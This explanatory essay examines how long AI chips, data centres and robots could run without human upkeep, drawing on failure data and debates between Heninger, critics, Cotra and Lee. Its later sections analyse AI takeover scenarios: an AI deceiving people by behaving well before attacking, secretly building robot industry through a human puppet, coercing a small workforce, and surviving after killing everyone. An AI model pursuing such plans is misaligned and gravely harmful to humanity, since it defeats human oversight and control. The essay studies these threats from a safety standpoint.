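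Other parts may fail before the chips do. Suppose that one pump circulates coolant for the whole cluster and has a 10% chance of breaking down each year, which gives it only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If it breaks, thousands of working chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid overheating. If pumps failed independently and each could do the whole job, the chance that at least one would last ten years would be 58% with two pumps and 72% with three. But a leak in a shared pipe could still disable all three. The same kind of common-cause failure can destroy every copy of a file.

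Real clusters have many shared parts. On Titan, up to 32 GPUs in each cage shared cooling, power and network connections. Of Delta's eight system-wide outages during the study, three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. GPU failures caused none of them. In Meta's newer run, cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but people were maintaining that cooling system.

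Designers can duplicate shared parts too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of the switches connecting Alibaba's servers to its network have a critical error or crash each month. Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so a server stays online if one of them crashes. Automatic restarts would also help keep a datacenter running without staff, but probably not for long by themselves. In 54 days of Llama 3 training, three stops needed significant human work, an average of one every 18 days.

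### Machines that ran without repair

Microsoft tested an unattended data centre by leaving 855 servers in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Scotland for two years from 2018. Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives their failure rate as one-eighth that of a control group on land. According to TechRadar, six of the undersea servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of the 135 on land (5.9%). Some reports from 2020 put the undersea failures at eight, which would still make the undersea rate less than a fifth of the land rate. With so few failures, chance could have changed the ratio a lot. Using the count of six, a standard 95% range puts the land failure rate at about three to 24 times the undersea rate.

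Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* attributes the result mainly to the sea's steady temperature and the nitrogen that filled the cylinder. Both explanations are physically plausible, because a steady temperature puts less strain on solder and metal corrodes less without oxygen. A building that nobody needs to enter could therefore be a better place for servers than an ordinary one. But two years is too short to reach the wear-out phase, and the servers were not modern AI chips running at full power. Microsoft considered the experiment a success but has no plans to build another underwater data center.

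The two Voyager spacecraft have run much longer. NASA launched them in 1977, and nobody has touched their hardware since. Each carries three kinds of computer, with two of each. In November 2023 Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data because a memory chip had failed in the computer that prepares its transmissions. Engineers worked out which part of the memory had failed. No other single space was large enough for the lost code, so in 2024 they divided it up, stored the pieces in different places and changed the program to find them. Voyager 1 then began sending usable data again.

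The Voyagers may run out of power before their computers fail. Each spacecraft generates electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. At launch each had about 470 watts, less than a single H100 GPU can draw. The supply falls by about 4 watts a year, and NASA has been switching off heaters and instruments to save power.

The Voyager spacecraft's electronics have worked for nearly half a century without replacement parts, but that doesn't prove AI chips could. The Voyagers' computers are very simple by modern standards, and people on Earth have diagnosed their faults by radio throughout the mission. An AI system working without people would have to diagnose its own faults, using hardware that might be faulty.

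### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips in orbit, where the chips would also go unrepaired and would be exposed to radiation. For Google's Project Suncatcher, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested Google's Trillium AI chips in a proton beam. They estimate that a shielded chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad of radiation a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, or about 13 years in orbit. One chip absorbed 15,000 rad, equivalent to about a century in orbit, without a permanent failure from the accumulated dose.

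The test does not show that the chip would last a century, because the beam could deliver a thousand rad in a minute, which left out the slow wear that a chip would suffer over those years. Single particles also flip bits long before the total dose does any damage. The researchers saw about one silent error for every 17 rad, which would be about nine a year for each chip. They think this is probably acceptable for answering users' requests but say the effect on training needs more study.

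*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several generations behind them. Error correction can fix many of the flipped bits in ordinary chips. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, repeated calculations and checks on the final output. It also points out that reliable chips are not enough to make a service reliable. The solar panels, radiators and communication links have to survive too.

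Temperature is another problem, because there is no air to carry heat away. Google's planned orbit would keep the satellites in almost constant sunlight, whereas a satellite at the same height that entered the Earth's shadow on every orbit would heat and cool about 5,400 times a year, which would strain its solder.

*Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an H100 has trained a small language model in space. Keeping thousands of chips working there is much harder. Technicians on Earth replace failed chips by hand, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call impracticable in orbit. Their simplest solution is to launch extra chips. Like the unrepaired cluster, this can work for a planned five-year mission, but that wouldn't show that the satellites would last fifty years.

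### Physical life and economic life

Owners may replace chips that still work, which makes it harder to find out how long chips can last. How long chips last became a financial dispute in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI hardware over too many years. If a chip costs $30,000, a company that spreads the cost over six years records an expense of $5,000 a year, while one that spreads it over three records $10,000. The first company therefore reports $5,000 more profit in each of the first three years.

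The companies disagreed about how long servers stay useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the life it assumed for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta raised its figure to five and a half years.

Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate that GPUs in data centres last only one to three years. If H100s lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, the Llama 3 training run should have lost about 800 of them in 54 days, but faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused only 220 interruptions. The estimate could still be right if chips wear out rapidly in their second or third year.

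The blogger Sean Goedecke gathers evidence against the claim that AI chips typically last only one to three years. Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. An anonymous commenter said that fewer than 20% of the GPUs in an academic cluster had failed in six years, an average of less than 4% a year. These are anecdotes, as Goedecke acknowledges. Google's example includes only chips that survived, and a server can stay in service after technicians have replaced chips inside it. Even so, the anecdotes together make a typical life of one to three years look unlikely.

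A chip can also become uneconomic while it still works perfectly. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic had doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a five-year-old GPU does about one-eleventh of the work of a new one. An owner short of space or power may do better to replace it, but otherwise an old chip can be worth keeping for a long time. An H100 running constantly at 700 watts uses about $600 of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, so it is worth running as long as the value of its work exceeds that plus the cost of cooling and upkeep.

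An AI system that couldn't get new chips would keep using its old ones until they failed, even if they were far too slow to compete with newer models. Accounting schedules of three to six years are therefore a poor guide to how long such a system could run. Owners discard many chips that still work, so there is little evidence about how quickly chips fail after ten or fifteen years, when a cluster without repairs would depend on them most.

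## Who supplies the power, the parts and the labour

A cluster without repairs could stop long before its last chip failed, because it needs constant electricity and cooling. Both come from equipment outside the computers, and people run nearly all of it. People also make the spare parts and new chips. How long an AI system could last without people therefore depends on how soon it would need each of these supplies, and on whether machines could provide them instead.

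### How long the supplies last

Companies now describe data centres by the power they draw. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* lists a Michigan site at 30 megawatts, which its owner hopes to expand to 340. Meta designed Prometheus, its new campus in New Albany, Ohio, to draw about a gigawatt, as much as some 800,000 American homes use.

If the grid fails, a server's own power supply keeps it going for about a fiftieth of a second. Batteries then take over for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators usually have fuel for a day or two. A litre of diesel gives about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a 30-megawatt site would burn 180,000 litres a day, or six tanker loads. A one-gigawatt site would need 200 tankers a day, so generators are only a stopgap.

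If cooling fails, there is even less time. The heat from a 30-megawatt site would warm a 500-cubic-metre tank of chilled water by 10 °C in 12 minutes.

| What stops arriving | What keeps the site going | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Batteries, then generators | Minutes, then a day or two |
| Cooling | Water and air that are still cold | Minutes |
| Pumps, fans, cables and power supplies | Spares and duplicate equipment | Weeks to months |
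| New chips | The chips that still work | Years |

On 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, that hosts CME Group's futures markets. The site still had electricity, but the machines became too hot to use, and trading in oil, gold, government bonds and share indexes stopped for more than ten hours. CyrusOne, which operates the site, later said that workers had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. Staff restarted some of the chillers and brought in temporary ones. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because it expected from early reports that the interruption would be short.

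People caused this failure, so a site without people might have avoided it. But the repair also required people, and some of the equipment came from outside the building.

### Shortages of power and memory

Electricity is hard to get for new data centres. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it did not have enough buildings with power. Large electrical transformers can take two years or more to arrive. More recently, Core Automation, a startup that trains single models across distant data centres, said that power, grid equipment and land are now a bigger bottleneck than chips, as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 480*. The startup has a reason to stress this bottleneck because its method is a way around it, but Nadella had no such reason.

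Memory chips are scarce too, and new factories to make them take years to build. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for phones and laptops. By late 2025 SK Hynix, the largest supplier, had sold all the memory it would make in 2026. In December 2025 its competitor Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply bigger customers.

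These shortages limit how fast AI companies can expand, but a data centre that already has its chips and grid connection can keep running through them. They would matter more to its owner in a few years, when the data centre needed replacements.

### One chip, traced backwards

Nvidia designs the H100 but does not make it. Working back from the finished chip, the main steps are these:

| Step | What it involves | Who supplies it |
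|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Mounting the processor beside stacks of memory on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Insulating film | Separating the layers of wiring under the chip | Almost entirely Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company |
| Memory | Stacking thin memory chips and connecting them vertically | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Fabrication | Building billions of transistors on a silicon wafer over several months | TSMC; only Samsung and Intel have comparable factories |
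| Lithography | Printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | Only ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Mirrors for lithography | Focusing that light | Only Zeiss, in Germany |
| Wafers | Growing and slicing very pure silicon crystals | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, in Japan, make about half |
| Quartz | Lining the crucibles that hold the molten silicon | Mostly mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina |

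The lithography machine shows how difficult these steps are. A laser inside it hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that gives off ultraviolet light. Mirrors carry the light from a patterned plate to the wafer. The machine has more than 100,000 parts, and their suppliers have suppliers of their own.

A supply chain like this can fail even when every supplier is reliable. If a chip needed 100 suppliers with no substitutes, and each had a 99% chance of getting through a year without a serious stoppage, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did. In practice, companies keep stocks, and people find substitutes or repair the damage. If the people disappeared, the stocks would remain, but nobody would replenish them.

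### Whether killing everyone would doom the AI

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, answers that in a world like today's the AI would probably lose as well, because it would have killed the people who run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. Heninger says that GPUs last five to seven years and that much of the knowledge needed to make more is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship. Other organisations have found that knowledge hard to copy.

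Heninger considers four objections. The first is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. He grants that it might, but until it had tried, its survival would depend on untested skills. If it did try, its chipmaking and power stations would be much easier to notice than a hidden goal. The AI could instead enslave or persuade the people with the necessary skills, but there are many of them, spread around the world. Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger replies that the argument for an AI wanting to kill everyone usually assumes long-term goals, which would give it a reason to survive, though he accepts that murder-suicide would still be possible.

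Critics picture a much smaller AI. In one reply, all humans die, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The AI collects more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy. It keeps the chips cool and free of dust because it cannot yet replace them. Solar panels last about 30 years, so it has decades to learn how to make new ones. One opponent objected that generators would fail within weeks, but then agreed that an AI with its own solar panels could rebuild industry slowly.

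A grid can fail within seconds, as the one in Spain and Portugal did on 28 April 2025. Operators restarted it using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. This suggests that some hydroelectric plants could be useful to an AI after a collapse, though skilled people carried out the 2025 restart.

An AI could avoid the grid by using solar power, but it would probably need more than one chip and one panel. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each and together draw 9.1 kilowatts. A 400-watt panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so the AI would need about 114 panels, along with batteries for the night. The panels would cover the roof of a medium-sized shop and power a single copy of the weights, although one copy can work on several tasks at once. A smaller model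 would need fewer panels. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more than 12 million.

The AI would also have more time than Heninger's five to seven years, because owners often replace chips that still work. If 5% of the chips failed each year, 1,000 salvaged chips would take about 85 years to fall to 13. But if failures increased with age, as in the earlier example of a cluster without repairs, only 12 would be left after 15 years. The AI's deadline for making new chips therefore depends heavily on how the failure rate changes as chips age.

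### Robots that repair robots

In the critics' story, the two robots may be a weaker point than the chips. If each robot breaks at random about once a week, and a working robot can repair a broken one in a day, both will be broken at once after an average of 35 days, and neither can then repair the other. Five robots, making one repair at a time, would last an average of about 13 months before all were broken at once. If each robot breaks only once a year, however, even two would last an average of 184 years. All these figures assume an endless supply of spare parts.

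The AI would also need a simpler way to make chips. Critics suggest electron-beam lithography, which draws each pattern directly with a beam of electrons. These machines are much easier to build than ASML's but far slower. If a beam took two weeks to draw one layer on one wafer, a factory would need about 50,000 of the machines, more than any business would run, to keep up with an ASML machine that printed 150 wafers an hour.

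But a small AI would need very few chips. One electron-beam machine would take about three years to draw 80 layers on a wafer, which has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. Even if most of them were defective, the rest would be enough to replace losses in a system of 13 chips. So the critics are right that the minimum supply chain could be much slower and simpler than today's. But besides lithography, the AI would still have to purify the silicon, deposit and etch each layer, make the memory and package everything.

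In one plan for robotic industry on the Moon, advanced electronics are among the last things the colony could make for itself. Clark describes the plan, a 2016 paper by researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, who estimated that 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment could start a robotic economy there. The robots would begin with crude metals and machines like those of the 1700s and advance through six generations in a few decades. Computers, cameras and motors would keep coming from Earth until the later generations. An AI on an empty Earth would start with many more machines and spare parts, but it would have no outside supplier for anything it lacked.

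Heninger and the critics are mostly describing different situations:

| Premise | Heninger | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the system | Data centres on the public grid | A few chips with their own power |
| Time before it needs new chips | About five to seven years | Decades, with careful use and salvage |
| Robots | None that have shown they can do the work | At least enough to maintain one another |
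| When it learns to make chips | Before it kills anyone | Afterwards |

Heninger seems right about an AI that depended on large data centres and had no capable robots, but a small AI with durable robots could, as the critics argue, probably survive for a long time and perhaps rebuild. One commenter complained that Heninger's post overstates the AI's problems because it doesn't look for solutions from the AI's point of view. That is fair, since the post does not discuss scavenging or a smaller system. But the critics' AI would get only one attempt, and it would have to discover which skills it lacked after everyone who could help had died.

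An AI might prefer to build the robots before attacking people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes control of one country through a human puppet, secretly builds a robot economy there, and attacks everyone else only when it no longer needs people. The post calls chip factories the main difficulty and suggests that building the robot economy might take about a year. That seems too short, because experienced companies usually need several years to build one advanced chip factory. A robot economy as large as the world's would also be hard to hide, as the post acknowledges.

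### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems with enough machines and industry to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026, first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence). She writes that such systems would have to "continuously battle entropy like our own bodies do" just to avoid losing power. They would also have to grow, which would eventually require mines, factories and new sources of energy. An AI that kept 13 chips running on a roof would persist but would not meet her definition.

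Cotra chose this milestone partly because people keep arguing about whether AGI has already arrived, whereas it is easy to picture a world where all the humans have died and the machines carry on. Reaching it also depends on what people have built, since an AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient if the station has no robots.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects it decades later. His median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it comes within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

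Lee relies mainly on the history of robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well, and he knew of no breakthrough they needed. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held the company back. Ten years ago, Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

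Cotra and Lee also disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year. Cotra thinks these robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

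Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that growth and falling costs become predictable once they start, but said this would not solve the problem of repairs. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, annual doubling would produce about 20 million in total after ten years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after about 16. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, whereas Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion. Even if they agreed on the growth rate, they could still disagree about when there will be enough robots, because they differ over how many are needed and whether useful ones exist yet.

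The result also depends on how long robots last. If they lasted only a year, about half of those 20 million would already have worn out. Durability also determines what their labour costs. Before repairs and electricity, a $94,000 robot working 16 hours a day costs about $3 an hour if it lasts five years, $16 if it lasts one year and $193 if it lasts a month. This supports Lee's claim that a robot with an elbow motor that fails every week would not be worth buying, however clever it was.

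#### Knowledge in the chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Heninger makes the same point about apprenticeship.

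Cotra answered that companies would profit from training AI on this work, so it might already have the knowledge by then. She also argued that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer depends on profit, but Lee doubted that replacing workers would make a factory run much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that efforts to make chips in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained people.

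These incentives are strong in a chip factory, but Collier asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where the incentive to automate each job is weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history from one broad course of training. That seems possible for ordinary physical tasks. General training seems less likely to teach the unrecorded quirks of a particular machine, so the AI would need time to experiment and would have to finish before its stockpile of parts ran out.

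Both also considered alternatives to ordinary robots. Lee compared the human body to a bird, which can land on a branch as no aeroplane can, and said that matching the body might require a technology not based on steel and plastic. Cotra thought that AI might develop such a technology before it had enough ordinary robots, because superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee expects such discoveries to take much longer, and there is little evidence about how fast a mind far beyond human ability could make them.

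#### AI with a small human workforce

Cotra also proposed a weaker milestone, in which an AI population relies on about a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Millions of robots would do the rest of the physical work. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Even if robots could do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there for the other 1%.

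Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain AI today. If the number is 50 million, automating 99% of their work would leave enough work for 500,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave enough for 5,000. Lee's experience with Waymo suggests that going from 99% to 99.99% could take many years. More people would be needed than these figures suggest, because workers at different mines are too far apart to cover for one another.

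Cotra and Lee would both like someone to measure this. Cotra wants a map of the whole chain that shows how many people and machines each step needs, updated as the numbers change. She would also watch the quality of robot hands and how quickly factories make humanoids. Lee would watch how much humanoids cost and how easy they are to repair. Specialised robots worry him less, because one bolted to a factory floor usually still needs a person to bring it parts and fix it. Cotra would take any steady replacement of human work as a sign that her forecast was on track.

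### What robots can do now

Robot hands are improving on the points that Lee raised, though the evidence comes largely from the companies that make them. Most robot hands gear their motors so heavily, often by 100 to 1 or more, that the motors can't sense what the fingers touch. *Neo's amazing new hands*, by Koetsier, describes a hand from 1X with ratios of 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, so that a finger gives way when pushed and the motor registers the force. But *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that came up in the debate, argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the enormous sums investors are spending on their training. One of his reasons, as Collier summarised it, is a lack of sensors to record what human touch detects. Meta's researchers have since described a thin glove, Tactus, that records fingertip force and hand position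 while a person works. This partly answers the objection, but measuring force at selected points captures much less than skin does.

Data centres provide a more direct test. Several outlets have summarised a WIRED investigation into Meta's trials of robots that do technicians' work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists the tasks as swapping network cables, restarting servers, cutting power and reseating hardware. Two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been handling cables in Altoona, Iowa, and one-armed wheeled robots from ABB are on trial at Prometheus. A simpler device, a mechanical finger that presses a power button when a person triggers it remotely, is already in service.

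The robots still need supervision. According to Techstrong.it, they can be slower than technicians, run short of battery power and have trouble with tightly packed cables. tbreak reports that one inspection robot can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. That should be easy to fix with a better camera, but for now a person has to read the warning lights, so the robot is far from able to run a building.

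Even so, this is progress, since robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks, as Bai (2026) recalls in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*. One technician told WIRED that the new machines could take over up to 80% of some people's workload if the trials succeed. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turns this into a stronger claim, warning that robots could replace 80% of the human roles. Both versions rest on one worker's guess. If it were right about everyone, a site with work for 100 technicians would still need 20, who would probably get the hardest repairs.

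Other companies are also at an early stage in using robots in data centres. ServerNews reports that Hyperscale Data plans to put 143 humanoid robots in its Michigan data centre for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The first 30 will go to a training laboratory, where they will learn alongside people. Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, describes robot dogs that can already patrol by themselves and detect leaks or overheating equipment, but report what they find to human technicians.

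So far this fits Lee's prediction that robots will take over parts of a job while people do the rest. It does not refute Cotra's ten-year forecast, which has most of its time left to run, and the companies involved are trying to automate. Meta told reporters that it needs more workers. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects building factories and data centres to need hundreds of thousands of people. Neither statement shows that AI's dependence on people will last, because a construction boom can employ more people in total even as each finished data centre needs fewer.

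### Why dependence does not make people safe

If Heninger's argument is right, an AI with long-term goals has a reason not to kill everyone yet, but that reason is much less of a safeguard against people losing control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still needing people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, and have often treated them badly.

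An AI might also need only a small part of humanity. Fifty million people are about 0.6% of everyone alive. The true number would be higher because they would need food, medicine and replacements when they grew old, but the argument does not show that it must be close to eight billion. These people would become easier to control as automation reduced their number. Cotra is particularly worried about when a few thousand people would be enough, because an AI could then coerce them or rely on volunteers.

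An AI might pay people to work for it. Clark imagines an AI running on stolen computers that hires people to wear gloves like Tactus, so that it can guide their hands and learn from their movements. Lee hopes people would refuse to live under an AI that directed everything they did. But someone who takes a well-paid job repairing pumps may not know who is giving the orders, and each worker's refusal would achieve little unless others refused too.

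An AI with hostile goals could also wait, behaving well for years while people built the robots and tested them in the open. Heninger expects people to notice an AI that practises making chips or running a power grid. They probably would notice if it practised in secret, but they might not object if they had asked it to do the work. Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. Bai quotes a manager at the chip maker Analog Devices who says that more and more customers want humanoid robots to run their data centres, since the buildings could then be kept hotter and unlit.

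Finally, an AI could attack too early because it misjudged what it needed. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are replaceable. The AI might be unsure too, or wrongly confident. It could plan for power, chips and robots but overlook the company that makes the insulating film, and discover the mistake only when stocks ran out. The vending-machine agent made a far simpler error about its supplies when it declared its business closed because a delivery had not yet arrived. If Heninger is right, an AI that made this kind of mistake would eventually stop, but the people would already be dead by then.
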